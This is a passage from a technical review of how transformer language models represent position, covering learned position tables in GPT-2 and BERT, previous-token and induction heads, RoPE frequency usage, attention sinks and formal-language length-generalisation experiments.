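GPT-2's table departs from this ideal at both ends. In OpenAI's models, the first hundred or so rows lie further apart than later ones and extend into other directions. The first and last rows are outliers. The first position seems to have a special role, since *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) reports that its key aligns strongly with the constant part of the heads' queries, while the keys of all other positions point away from that part. Heads therefore tend to attend to the first token whatever it is.

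The pattern also extends beyond three dimensions. In *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, Song and Zhong (2024) averaged a model's internal vectors at each position over thousands of texts, which cancels most of the content and leaves a positional component. This component occupied about 11 dimensions per layer in GPT-2 and between 12 and 13 in BERT. In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) found a regular curve in GPT-2's middle layers in every pairing of the six main directions. In the rotary model LLaMA, they found only a tail of early positions leading into a shapeless cloud, and they could not tell whether RoPE was responsible.

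The position vectors in GPT-2's table lie mostly along directions in which the token vectors vary little, and they are concentrated in about 40 of the 768 coordinates. Song and Zhong found a similar separation inside the model, where the positional and content components had an average cosine similarity of about 0.05, compared with about 0.1 for random vectors. Adding a position vector to a token vector therefore mixes the two very little, so a head whose query and key matrices pick out the position directions can compare positions with little interference from the tokens.

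### Similarity patterns in other models

Periodic position tables are common but not universal. In *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, Luo and Love (2025) calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of rows in the position tables of several model families, then averaged it for each distance between positions. One of these families, CodeParrot, uses GPT-2's design but was trained on Python code.

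| Model | Parameters | Similarity as distance grows |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | all sizes | smooth, regular oscillation |
| Galactica | 125M and 1.3B | periodic |
| Galactica | 6.7B | closer to a simple decrease |
| OPT | 350M | periodic, much like GPT-2 |
| OPT | 125M, 1.3B, 2.7B and 6.7B | no clear periodicity |
| CodeParrot | 110M | periodic, but unlike GPT-2 of similar size |
| CodeParrot | 1.5B | unlike both the smaller CodeParrot and GPT-2 of the same size |
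| GPT-2 design, neuroscience articles | 124M | weak decrease for about 450 tokens, then below zero and back |

OPT's periodic model is its second smallest, so size alone can't explain the difference. Luo and Love also doubt that the oscillations reflect the structure of text, since the peaks fall at different distances in different models. They leave open whether the oscillations help or are an artefact of training.

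In most of these tables, nearby rows are more similar than distant ones. Nearby words tend to be related, which could explain this pattern, but something else may also contribute. One of the neuroscience models was trained on text in permuted order, and its table showed the same weak decrease in similarity with distance.

Wang and Chen (2020), in *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?*, measured how predictably the rows change with position. They fitted a linear formula on four fifths of 512 rows to calculate a row's position from its 768 numbers, then tested it on the remaining fifth. They also tested whether a similar formula could tell which of two rows comes later.

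| Table | Average error in position | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Sinusoidal | 0 | 5.1% |
| GPT-2 | 1.0 | 1.6% |
| RoBERTa | 6.1 | 7.2% |
| BERT | 34.1 | 19.7% |

The first test measures smoothness more than separation. A table of random rows would fail it because no row could be predicted from the others, even though random rows are easy to tell apart. BERT's large error therefore means that its table is irregular, not that BERT confuses positions 34 tokens apart.

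Wang and Chen suggest that the training task explains the contrast. A model trained to fill in blanks receives the words on both sides of each blank and can often predict the missing word from those nearby, without needing the blank's exact position in the text.

### Translation invariance

If the rows of a position table progress by a fixed rule, the dot product of two rows should depend only on how many positions apart they are. A table with this property is translation-invariant. Rows spaced evenly around a circle have this property exactly. Rows spaced evenly along a helix have it except for the helix's rise, which adds c²mn to the dot product of rows m and n, where c is the rise per row.

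Wennberg and Henter (2021), in *The Case for Translation-Invariant Self-Attention in Transformer-Based Language Models*, measured how nearly real tables meet it. They put the dot products of all pairs of rows into a matrix and found the closest matrix whose entries depend only on distance. Their score is

R² = 1 − (squared error of the closest matrix) / (total squared variation of the entries)

A score of 1 means that distance explains all the variation. In ALBERT, a more compact relative of BERT, both the score and the average result on five language benchmarks rose from the first version to the second, which was trained for longer. This is weak evidence that invariance itself helps, since longer training could have caused both increases.

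A separate experiment by Wennberg and Henter comes closer to testing cause. They kept ALBERT's position table and added to each head's scores a smooth function of distance alone, built from five bell-shaped curves. This took 2,160 extra parameters, compared with 65,536 in the table. Results improved on seven of eight language tasks, by at most 1.3 points. The new function evidently supplied only a little useful information about distance that the table lacked.

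BERT did 90% of its training on sequences of 128 tokens and the rest on sequences of 512, so its later positions were trained less. In most BERT models, the regular pattern in these matrices is much clearer in the first 128 rows, and Wang and Chen found a visible break at position 128. In the versions of BERT that distinguish capital letters, rows 385 to 512 are almost uniformly similar, and Wennberg and Henter suggest that these rows are nearly untrained. RoPE avoids this problem because its angles need no training.

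### Looking one token back

The most convincing reason for a regular table is that it lets a head use one operation at every position. Suppose a head should attend to the previous token. With unrelated rows, its query and key matrices would have to link row 2 to row 1, row 3 to row 2, and so on through the whole table. If instead each row is the previous one turned by the same rotation R, so that pₘ₊₁ = Rpₘ, a single choice of the combined matrix M is enough. With M = R, the positional part of the score is

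pₘᵀ R pₙ = (Rᵀpₘ)ᵀ pₙ = pₘ₋₁ᵀ pₙ

All rows have the same length, so this is largest when n = m − 1 for every m. What the head learns at position 50 therefore also works at position 400. Using R² instead would make the head attend two tokens back.

In *Absolute Position Embedding Learns Sinusoid-like Waves for Attention Based on Relative Position*, Yamamoto and Matsuzaki (2023) treated each of the 768 columns of RoBERTa's learned position table as a signal over 512 positions and found strong waves at a limited set of frequencies. Twelve dimensions accounted for 92% of the table's variation. They then factored each head's matrix M to compare queries and keys coordinate by coordinate. In a first-layer head, the same waves appeared in both, with the keys shifted by about 2.5 tokens relative to the queries.

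To look Δ tokens back, a head must turn each wave by Δω radians, where ω is the wave's frequency in radians per token. Yamamoto and Matsuzaki found that the angles in such heads rise roughly in proportion to frequency. The waves therefore peak together near the preferred distance and partly cancel further away, as rotary pairs do in a head that targets a fixed distance.

This explains attention to a neighbourhood better than attention to exactly one token. RoBERTa's fastest strong waves repeat about every 8.5 tokens, so they lose only about a quarter of their height one token from the peak. Yet one eighth-layer head puts nearly all its attention on the previous token. This sharp peak vanished when Yamamoto and Matsuzaki removed the word vectors, and mostly vanished when they removed the position vectors instead. It survived when they shuffled the words. The head therefore seems to depend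 on both kinds of vector, but not on any particular pair of adjacent words.

A retraining experiment supports the idea that the heads' shared operation shapes the table. Yamamoto and Matsuzaki inserted three meaningless tokens after every real one, reset RoBERTa's position table to random values and trained only the table. The new table made the unchanged heads attend to every fourth token. In effect, the rows for positions 1, 5 and 9 now worked like rows for adjacent positions. For the spread-out sentence "This is an …", the model predicted "exercise" and "essay" instead of the "and" and "the" it had predicted with the original table.

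Song and Zhong point out that if the positional part of the score varies smoothly and is highest at one position, nearby positions must score nearly as high. They see this as an explanation of why so many heads attend locally. In over 43% of GPT-2's heads, the positional part peaks at the current token for more than 80% of positions. Smoothness also makes it hard for such a head to single out one token from its neighbours.

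Learned position tables are not always smooth. Song and Zhong trained a small transformer to add numbers written as strings of digits, a task that depends on each digit's exact position, and the model's positional component had abrupt breaks. The ten lowest frequencies explained about half of the similarity pattern, compared with over 99% in GPT-2. The model got more than 99% of sums right at the lengths it trained on but fewer than 20% for numbers shorter than five digits, so what it had learned about position did not carry over to other lengths.

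### Distinct rows and small separations

A bidirectional model could not tell apart two positions with the same vector, however smooth the table is. Cirrincione's theorem rules out such duplicate vectors in the best possible table, but its conditions are stricter than they look.

The proof assumes that the best table has two identical rows, then shifts them slightly in opposite directions. If the loss has different gradients with respect to the two rows, some such shift lowers it, so the table was not the best. The conditions guarantee that the gradients differ.

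Another condition is that the loss grows without limit as the entries of the table grow. BERT and GPT-2 don't meet it as they stand, because both rescale the sum of token and position vectors, which keeps the loss finite however large the rows get. A penalty on large weights, which is common in training, would fix this. The requirement that different positions hold different words on average is easy to meet when every text starts at position 1, since sentences tend to open with certain words. But text generators typically train on windows cut from running text, where the words at positions 500 and 501 have almost the same distribution, so the requirement is barely met.

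The theorem assumes that swapping two positions makes predictions worse, which is close to assuming its conclusion. If two positions had the same vector, a bidirectional model would treat them as interchangeable, so swapping their tokens, along with any words to be predicted there, could not raise the loss. The last step of the proof also has a gap, because it infers that a sum over all positions is nonzero from differences between individual terms, which can cancel. The conclusion is still plausible, but the theorem supports it less than it appears to.

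The theorem also sets no minimum distance, so two rows can be distinct and almost identical. Cirrincione measured the smallest distance between any two rows while training BERT to classify film reviews. It stayed at about 0.35 for a pretrained table and 0.70 for one that started from random values. The random table already satisfied the theorem before training, so the measurement hardly tests the theorem. The smallest distance was lower in the pretrained table, so pretraining seems to have made the rows more ordered by bringing some of them closer together.

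Cirrincione also proposes a standard for how far apart rows should be. Each position has its own distribution of words, and the Hellinger distance d measures how much two of these distributions differ, from 0 for identical ones to √2 for ones with no word in common. The *stress* of a table compares its distances with these:

stress = Σ (‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ²

where both sums run over all pairs of positions. A stress of 0 means a perfect match. On short film-review sentences, sinusoidal vectors with 768 coordinates score 272 and random vectors 1,337.

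These values are large mostly because the vectors are long. Each sinusoidal vector has a length of √384, or about 19.6, and the distance between vectors for positions 10 to 100 apart is typically 16 to 20, while no Hellinger distance exceeds 1.41. Shrinking every vector by the same factor would greatly reduce the stress without changing which positions resemble each other, and a head's trained matrices can apply any such factor. Cirrincione warns that stress does not predict accuracy.

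Correlation avoids the problem of size. For pretrained BERT, the distances between rows have a correlation of only 0.168 with the Hellinger distances, so differences in word distribution account for about 3% of the variation in the distances between rows. The rows do still follow the order of the text. When Cirrincione compared a nearer and a farther position with the same starting position, the farther one had the closer vector only 25% of the time, versus about 50% for random vectors.

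BERT's table reflects distance in the text much better than it reflects which words tend to occur at each position. This fits the explanation from shared operations, since a head that attends to the previous token depends on the order of the rows, not on word frequencies. The test is rough, however, because the word distributions came from film reviews rather than BERT's pretraining text.

### How finely GPT-2 uses its table

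An experiment on the smallest GPT-2 tests whether heads depend on the small differences between neighbouring rows. It replaces each row with the average of its group of consecutive rows, then runs the model without retraining. With groups of 5, 10 or 20 rows, the output hardly changes. For a prompt in which word order determines whether "apple" or "orange" should come next, the model still gives the right word a probability above 99%. Performance starts to break down with groups of 50 to 100.

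The attention patterns barely change either. GPT-2's main previous-token heads, in its third, fourth and fifth layers, still attend to the previous token when each run of ten positions shares one vector. Two heads in the first layer, however, do depend on the exact rows. The evidence is mostly individual prompts and attention plots, so small losses in accuracy could have gone unnoticed.

The frequencies in the table help explain where the breakdown begins. Yamamoto and Matsuzaki found that GPT-2, unlike RoBERTa, has mainly slow waves, which take more than 51 tokens to repeat. Averaging such a wave over 10 positions lowers its height by at most 6%, and over 20 positions by at most 23%. Averaging over 50 positions removes 98% of a wave that repeats every 51 tokens. When the groups are small, the heads can therefore still use the table to find a token's rough position, but not its order within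 a group.

They get that order from the causal mask, much as NoPE models do, through early heads that spread their attention evenly over all the tokens so far. A second edit confirms that later heads rely on this. The edit leaves the table intact but stops every fifth token from attending to its predecessor in the first four layers, which disrupts the previous-token head in layer five.

Other work on GPT-2 finds heads that pass on position. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) identifies five heads in the second and third layers that re-encode a token's position in their output. *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024) finds a useful signal in how much attention a token gives to the first token, which generally falls as the text goes on. Swapping these amounts between tokens affected the model's ability to complete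 acronyms.

The positional signal in GPT-2's third layer is a new helix that lies in nearly the same three directions as the position table but follows a different path. The early previous-token heads use queries that point along this curve, so the score rises with each later token. On a circle of radius 1 that repeats every 51 tokens, it rises by about 0.12 per token. If the query pointed straight at the previous token's place on the circle, the score would drop by only 0.0075 one step from the peak, about a sixteenth as much.

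A score that rises with position would normally be highest for the last token in the text, but the causal mask hides every token after the current one. The heads also give the current token a lower score than the tokens around it, so the previous token gets the highest score. This method needs a causal mask, so it doesn't work in BERT or RoBERTa.

These early heads need fine detail in the new signal. Averaging the signal in groups of 10 just before the third-layer head badly damages that head's pattern. The same edit just before the fifth-layer head does little harm, because that head mostly combines what the earlier heads have computed. The fifth-layer head gives the previous token about a hundred times as much attention as all other tokens together, compared with about twice as much for the fourth-layer head. It has difficulty when two adjacent tokens are identical, a case where a head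 with no positional signal fails.

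## Which rotary frequencies trained models use

RoPE fixes how fast each pair of dimensions rotates, but training determines how large the queries and keys are in each pair, and so how much each frequency can add to an attention score. In the models researchers have measured, queries and keys are largest in the slow pairs. Fast pairs matter most in a small number of heads, including those that attend to the current or previous token.

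### Where the size lies

Barbero and colleagues studied Gemma 7B, whose heads each have 128 rotary pairs and a base of 10,000. They ran ten Shakespeare quotes through the model and measured the length of every query pair and key pair, averaged over the 16 heads in each layer. In every layer, the slow pairs were much longer on average than the fast ones, though the first and last layers also had some fairly long fast pairs. The pattern was very similar for Italian, Chinese, Python code and arithmetic. The value vectors, which RoPE doesn't rotate, did not show it, so the rotation is the likely cause.

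The large pairs begin at about 0.0006 radians per token in Gemma 7B. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has a base of 500,000, Barbero and colleagues place the start at pair 40 of 64. They give its frequency as about 0.0001, but their formula gives 0.00027. The larger base therefore roughly halved the starting frequency, while the share of pairs slower than it rose from about 20% to 38%. Barbero and colleagues suggest that a larger base helps by giving the model more pairs that are slow enough to be useful.

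The imbalance in frequency use arises during training. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026), in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, found that Qwen2.5-1.5B used all frequencies almost equally before training and mostly low ones afterwards. Oka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency Bands in RoPE*, report a band of unusually large pairs in several models. According to the summary of their work in *LeRoPE* (2026), the band appears early in pretraining, and the base and the training length together determine where it lies. Oka and colleagues also found that performance changed little when they stopped rotating all pairs slower than the band.

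### Why size is only an upper bound

The lengths of a query pair and a key pair set the amplitude of their wave in the score, but the angle between them can reduce their contribution to zero. Even a large contribution can have no effect, because adding the same number to every key's score leaves the attention weights unchanged. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie measure each pair by its average squared amplitude, which reflects the score more directly than separate averages of the two lengths, but also doesn't show whether the pair's contribution is large or changes the attention weights.

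A pair can have a large effect on attention scores but depend little on position, as one head in Gemma 7B shows. The head attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the token that marks the start of the text. One of the head's most prominent pairs turns only 0.0002 radians per token. Barbero and colleagues report that this pair's dot product is about −85 for ordinary keys, within a possible range of −141 to 141, and about +25 for the start token. After division by √256, the pair raises the start token's score by 6.9 relative to an ordinary key's, which multiplies the ratio of their attention weights by about a thousand. But moving an ordinary key by one position changes the pair's contribution to its score by less than 0.002.

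Over the model's training length of 8,192 tokens, the pair turns a little more than a quarter of a circle. Given the starting angles of the vectors that Barbero and colleagues report, the pair's contribution stays positive for the start token and negative for ordinary keys throughout that length. The start token's contribution would turn negative after about 11,300 tokens, which fits their expectation that the mechanism fails in long enough texts.

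### Heads that find the current or previous token

Two heads in Gemma 7B's first layer have unusually large fast pairs. One attends to the current token and the other to the previous one. Barbero and colleagues found the link between large fast pairs and these attention patterns consistent enough to identify such heads from their frequencies alone. A head in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B that attends to the current token also has unusually large fast pairs.

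Barbero and colleagues tested how closely these heads follow the construction for a peak at a chosen distance by comparing their scores with the highest value that the lengths of the query and key allow. A head that matched the construction exactly would reach 100% of that value at its target distance. Scores typically reach 70% to 90% in the two current-token heads they measured, but only 18% to 45% in the previous-token head. Their description of the match as "strikingly similar" is generous for that last head.

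The previous-token head is still very selective. In the tabulated text, the previous token scores between 10.6 and 30 higher than the current one, so it gets at least 40,000 times the weight. But the table covers only the first few tokens of a text, so it doesn't show the effect of near-repeats dozens of tokens away.

Other parts of the model depend on such heads. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li Hengyu, 2026) studied induction, the ability to continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text. If "Mr Fodor" has appeared once, induction predicts "Fodor" after the next "Mr". This usually takes two heads. A previous-token head records in the vector of "Fodor" that "Mr" came before it, and a later head attends to a token with that record.

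Li Hengyu edited one previous-token head in each of three rotary models, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Llama 3 8B. A pair whose score peaks one token back contributes

cos((D − 1)θ) = cos θ cos(Dθ) + sin θ sin(Dθ)

The edit removes the sine term. The remaining term is highest at distance zero, so the pair now favours the current token. Induction disappeared in all three models. This is better evidence than size, because it shows that the model uses the rotation in that head.

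It doesn't rule out that a model could have learned another way. Two-layer models that Li Hengyu trained with a penalty on the same term still learned induction, but later. Experiments with a one-head model in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) suggest that frequencies have similarly distinct roles in a simpler setting. The frequencies available to the head determine whether it does well on tasks about position or on tasks about content.

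### Unused dimensions in long-distance retrieval

A head that searches for content, by contrast, may need to find an answer 500 or 5,000 tokens back, and over that range a fast pair's contributions mostly cancel out. Chiang and Yogatama (2025), in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, tested whether models leave such pairs unused.

Their controlled test trained sets of queries, keys and values directly, without a surrounding language model. Each query had to retrieve its own value from a random selection of key–value pairs. With RoPE, training made the fast dimensions small, and removing them barely changed the loss, while removing the slow ones raised it sharply. Without RoPE, neither effect appeared. The right answer didn't depend on position, so the test shows that fast dimensions are a poor place to store content, but it can't show whether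 they help to find an exact position.

Chiang and Yogatama then gave three language models questions with 20 documents, one of which contained the answer. They selected the heads that attended most strongly from the question and answer back to the documents, and removed the fastest or slowest pairs from the queries of those heads only. Average accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Model | Nothing removed | Fastest 8 pairs | Fastest 16 | Slowest 8 | Slowest 16 |
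|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1 | 55.0 | 53.4 | 27.7 | 15.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 56.7 | 56.9 | 56.9 | 46.2 | 36.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.7 | 61.3 | 56.5 | 19.9 | 0.6 |

A quarter of the rotary pairs in these heads thus contributed almost nothing to accuracy. The slow pairs mattered most at long distances, at least in Llama. Without the slowest 8 pairs, Llama's accuracy fell from 60% to 14% when the answer was in the first document. It rose slightly, from 49% to 52%, when the answer was in the last document, next to the question.

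Qwen's accuracy collapsed regardless of the answer's position, which looks more like general damage than a failure to retrieve. If Qwen's slow pairs also direct attention to the start token by default, as they do in Gemma's apostrophe head, removing them would disrupt much more than retrieval.

The edits changed previous-token heads only if those heads also attended strongly to the documents, so the results don't imply that a model could work without its fast pairs. Chiang and Yogatama recommend only that developers consider alternatives to RoPE, or at least not use it in every head.

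### How training data selects frequencies

Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie explain the preference for slow pairs by the distances that matter in the training text. They define the contrast between distance D and distance zero for a pair with frequency θ as 1 − cos(Dθ). It rises until the pair has made half a turn, at

reach = π/θ

and then falls, so beyond this point a longer distance can look like a shorter one. The resolution is the shortest distance at which the contrast attains a chosen level τ:

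resolution = arccos(1 − τ)/θ

With τ = 0.5, a pair that turns 1 radian per token has a resolution of about 1 token and a reach of about 3. At 0.001 radians per token, they are about 1,000 and 3,100 tokens. Slowing a pair's rotation increases both by the same factor, so no single pair has both fine resolution and a long reach.

Suppose the useful information lies up to W tokens back. If a pair's reach must cover W, its frequency can be at most π/W. Within that limit, a faster pair has more contrast at every distance up to W, so the best frequency is π/W. The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions. Because they compare each distance with zero rather than with its neighbour, they favour pairs that broadly separate near from far. For W = 1,000, the chosen pair turns about 0.003 radians per token, and even with an amplitude of 10 its neighbour gap is at most about 0.03.

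To test whether training behaves this way, Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie generated sequences of 4,096 numbers, divided into blocks. All numbers in a block shared a hidden value of +1 or −1, with random noise added to each. A small two-layer network had to output the number 16 positions back. As the block length B rose from 32 to 2,048, the average frequency in the second layer fell roughly as 3.02/B, close to the predicted π/B.

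The fit is striking, but the target was always 16 positions back, and a head that had learned that exact offset would not need slower pairs for longer blocks. The networks probably relied at least partly on the rest of the block, which carries the same hidden value. If so, they learned to attend to an approximate location even though an exact one was available.

Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie found the same trend in text when they trained separate 12-layer models on school mathematics problems that needed 2, 5 or 10 operations. Problems with more operations spread related information over longer distances, and the models trained on them used lower frequencies. Ordinary language mixes short and long dependencies, so the researchers expect a range of frequencies to be useful for it rather than one.

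Another test slowed all of a trained model's pairs by the same factor, a method called position interpolation. The network was given eight labelled items and had to output the middle item's label. With 16 items, the unmodified network still attended the same number of tokens back. Halving every frequency moved its attention towards the new middle. Slowing the pairs thus lengthens a learned offset, which helps only if the task needs a longer offset on longer inputs.

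Arithmetic does not stretch in this way, because each sum stays the same length when the list of sums grows. With its rotary pairs slowed, Llama 2 7B got some answers right beyond its 4,096-token limit, but its accuracy dropped at all lengths. At 16K tokens, its perplexity on the answers was about 16, which is worse than the 10 it would get by guessing digits at random.

### Attention over the whole window

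Chen, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *HoPE*, found that attention faded steadily with distance only nearby, though a preference for slow pairs might suggest a steady fade throughout. They trained models of 125 million parameters on 512-token sequences, then gave them texts in which the same random token filled every position after the start marker. Averaged over all layers and heads, the attention scores first fell with distance and then rose again towards the beginning of the text. This U shape appeared with RoPE, with a learned position table and with KERPLE, which adds a trained distance penalty to the scores.

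In the rotary model, the U came mainly from pairs with frequencies between π/L and 2π/L, where L is the training length. Such a pair rotates between half a turn and a full turn within the window, so an aligned pair's cosine falls to its minimum and then rises. Slower pairs contributed a small, nearly constant amount.

The range overlaps with the other measurements. At Gemma 7B's training length, it runs from 0.0004 to 0.0008 radians per token, and the model's large pairs begin at 0.0006. In the theory of Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie, the lower end, π/L, is also the best frequency if useful information can lie anywhere in the window. Llama 3.1 fits less clearly. Its pair 40 falls in the range for 131,072 tokens after Meta's eightfold slowing of such pairs, but Meta first trained the model on sequences of 8,192 tokens, over which that pair made only a third of a turn.

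Chen and colleagues interpret these pairs differently from Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie. The pairs' influence was greatest early in training and later declined, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the model first learned a shortcut and then had to offset it. The decline is weak evidence for this, since other pairs may have become more useful. Chen and colleagues also describe their measure of influence as a pair's share of the variation, but as printed it reduces to the pair's share of the summed scores.

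The U describes a general tendency in small models. Because it is an average over heads, on text with no content to match, it would hardly show a few heads that attend to exactly one token.

### Separate clusters of queries and keys

In *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*, Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose that slow pairs matter because they preserve a default in which a typical query and key have a negative dot product. In Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and OLMo 7B, they found that before rotation, a head's keys form one tight cluster and its queries form another, consistent with the clustering that *TriAttention* measured. The dot product is typically negative because the two clusters point in somewhat opposite directions.

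The first token is an exception because its key is unusually short, so its dot product with any query is near zero. When all the other scores are negative, this near-zero score is the highest, so the head attends to the first token unless another key matches well. Researchers call such a token an attention sink, which lets a head do almost nothing when there is nothing useful to retrieve.

Rotation spreads each cluster out because tokens at different positions turn by different angles. Within the training length, the slow pairs turn too little to undo the separation between clusters, and the average query–key product becomes more negative. Beyond that length, the clusters begin to overlap and more keys get positive scores by chance. In Llama 3 8B, the sink's share of attention fell sharply after 8,192 tokens and then decayed towards zero. When Wertheimer and colleagues left out the rotation,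 the share stayed roughly constant.

They also prove that rotation shrinks the main direction of an idealised cluster by a factor between √2 and √d as the text grows. The factor is √2 if the cluster lies in a single pair and √d if it is spread evenly over all pairs.

On this account, a model can fail on long inputs because its heads start attending to irrelevant tokens, even if it doesn't confuse neighbouring positions. To prevent this, Wertheimer and colleagues designed RoPE-ID, which leaves half of each head unrotated and makes every pair in the other half complete at least two turns within the training length. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on 4K tokens and tested them on RULER. With standard RoPE, the score fell from 39.7 at 4K to 0.01 at 8K. With RoPE-ID and a correction that sharpens the softmax in longer texts, it fell only from 39.2 to 35.6. The standard model with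 YaRN did equally well at 8K, so the result supports their explanation but doesn't rule out others.

The fastest pair in RoPE-ID turns once every 32 tokens, compared with about every 6 in standard RoPE. This reduces the largest gap between the attention scores that a pair with amplitude 10 gives neighbouring positions from 9.6 to about 2. RULER scores within the training length barely fell, so either a gap of 2 is enough for most heads or the benchmark rarely requires an exact position.

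### Exact offsets, near and far

These measurements show that trained models use a few heads to locate nearby tokens and others to match content, which addresses part of the concern raised by the pessimistic proofs.

This division also helps attention retrieve some neighbours of distant tokens. Wu, Du and Peng argue that exact one-token offsets don't matter for most distant tokens but are essential for retrieving the element just before or after a target. Induction can often retrieve that element without resolving exact offsets at long range. If a text contains "the code is 7431" and the question comes 50,000 tokens later, a previous-token head has already recorded at "7431" that "is" came before it, and further heads can add more of the phrase. A later head then only needs to match this content and doesn't have to distinguish a distance of 50,000 from 50,001, although semantic reversal can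 still make it choose the wrong match.

The method fails when the content does not identify the place, such as when a model is asked for the 5,000th item in a list with many identical items. A head can in principle attend most strongly at any chosen distance, but the positional heads that Barbero and colleagues and Li Hengyu examined attend only to the current or previous token. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, too few to reserve one for each distance in its 131,072-token window. One head could serve many distances if earlier layers rotated its query by the right angle in every fast pair, but none of these measurements shows a model doing so.

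If trained models lack heads that attend to an exact distant position, RoPE may not be the reason. Attending to exactly the 5,000th token back seldom helps a model predict ordinary text, and training that rewards only an approximate location would favour slow pairs even if fast pairs could pick out the exact position.

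## Training experiments that vary the spacing

Trained models' preference for slow pairs could come from RoPE itself or from their training text. One way to separate these causes is to train models that differ only in spacing. The most controlled experiments use artificial languages, in which a string of any length either follows a rule or breaks it.

### Rotations that repeat exactly

Jerad and colleagues compare standard RoPE with a version in which every pair of dimensions returns to exactly the same angle after a whole number of tokens. They prove that exact repetition lets a model test a position modulo m (the remainder when the position is divided by m). The test works in texts of any length.

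An attention head can find a token's position modulo m by using the start token, at position 0, as a fixed reference. For example, suppose m = 2 and a rotary pair of dimensions makes half a turn per token. If every query is the same before rotation, its score with the start token can be C at even positions and −C at odd ones, while all other keys score 0. If C is large, the start token gets nearly all the weight at even positions and almost none at odd ones. If the start token's value is 1 and all other values are 0, the head's output is close to 1 at even positions and close to 0 at odd ones.

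For this to work at every length, C must be large enough for the weights on lower-scoring tokens to round to zero. With C = 10, the start token's weight at even positions would fall to one half in a text of about 22,000 tokens, because so many small weights add up. The required C grows roughly with the square of m, since more remainders have to fit around the circle. The software also has to look up each angle in a table with m entries, because multiplying large positions by the frequency would introduce rounding errors that break the repetition.

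Standard RoPE never repeats exactly, so it can't use this construction. A head can still look back a fixed number of tokens, k, until the text is long enough to contain a near-repeat whose score is too close to the target's. In 32-bit arithmetic, the weights on other tokens round to zero only if their scores are at least about 104 below the target's. A head that used only the fastest pair would therefore need a scale of about 2,600 to exclude other tokens up to 18 positions from its target. More precise arithmetic and larger scales can extend the range to any chosen length, but no fixed number format works for all lengths.

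If the whole encoding repeats exactly every M tokens, the previous token is harder to pick out, because the tokens M and 2M places before it have the same positional signal. Jerad and colleagues prove that no such model can check, for strings of every length, whether two given letters are adjacent. Such a model also can't tell whether a string contains an even number of 1s, because the encoding gives each token's position modulo M, not a count of the 1s.

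### Results on strings of up to 500 letters

Jerad and colleagues trained five-layer transformers on strings of up to 40 letters and tested them on strings of 41 to 500 letters, with 512 strings at each length. They ran every setting with five random seeds and three learning rates. Their main measure is the longest perfect length, the length up to which a model makes no mistakes. A score in the forties means the model made mistakes on strings only slightly longer than those in training.

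Two of the languages consist of strings with repeating patterns. One contains even-length strings of the letter a, and the other contains "ab" repeated any number of times. The best periodic RoPE model was perfect up to length 500 on both. The best standard RoPE models, across all bases, reached 65 and 98, and the best NoPE models reached 41 and 96.

Jerad and colleagues chose the periods of the periodic models to suit the tasks, which gave those models an advantage. The result shows that a model can learn the modulo test in training if its encoding has the right period. The figures come from the best of 15 runs, so they are weaker evidence of how reliably this happens. A periodic sinusoidal signal added to the token vectors failed on both languages, with best scores of 41 and 44, although under the theorem it has the same power as periodic RoPE. Jerad and colleagues suggest that later layers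 may overwrite an added signal more easily.

The other three tasks test whether a string ends with a, starts with a, or contains "ab". The mean longest perfect lengths were:

| Base | Ends with a | Starts with a | Contains "ab" |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoPE | 50.8 | 470.5 | 92.9 |
| 10⁻¹² | 95.0 | 199.5 | 61.9 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 81.3 | 166.7 | 58.7 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 99.8 | 199.1 | 55.2 |
| 1 | 54.8 | 204.9 | 46.6 |
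| 10⁴ | 45.5 | 146.9 | 49.8 |
| 10⁸ | 65.7 | 293.3 | 47.2 |
| 10¹² | 58.9 | 402.9 | 46.1 |

Standard RoPE beats NoPE at six of the seven bases when the answer depends on the last letter, but does worse than NoPE at every base on the other two tasks. Jerad and colleagues conclude that RoPE helps a model retrieve a nearby symbol but can interfere with using distant ones.

The frequencies may explain much of the variation between bases. The eight heads share a width of 64, so each has only four rotary pairs. At a base of 10,000, these turn 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 radians per token. Over 40 tokens, the second pair turns 4 radians and the third 0.4, so both reach angles not seen in training when the strings get longer. At a base of 10¹², the three slower pairs each turn at most half a radian in 500 tokens. At a base of 1 or below, every pair passes through the full circle during training. The usual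 base of 10,000 therefore produces more new angles than the others do, which could be why it came last on the first two tasks.

Bases below 1 speed the pairs up. Because positions are whole numbers, turning 10 radians per token has the same effect as turning 2.57 radians backwards. At a base of 10⁻⁴, the four pairs effectively turn 1, −2.57, −0.53 and 0.97 radians per token, so all are fast. That base did best on the last letter. The best rotary setting for the first letter was the largest base, which leaves three pairs almost motionless. This matches the pattern in trained language models, where fast pairs locate nearby tokens and slow ones help match content at a distance.

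At the largest base, RoPE's disadvantage on the first letter nearly disappeared, with an average accuracy of 98.8% against 98.9% for NoPE. The gap in perfect runs, 402.9 against 470.5, looks large because a single wrong answer ends a run. The runs also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 125 at this base.

The "ab" result is harder to interpret. The task seems to require looking back one token and then remembering what was there, so RoPE should have an advantage. But the proof uses unrotated dimensions for the second step, and the experiment rotated every dimension. The task's definition also allows a two-letter alphabet, in which any string with an a somewhere before a b must contain "ab". A model can then solve the task without checking whether the letters are adjacent.

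### From formal languages to language models

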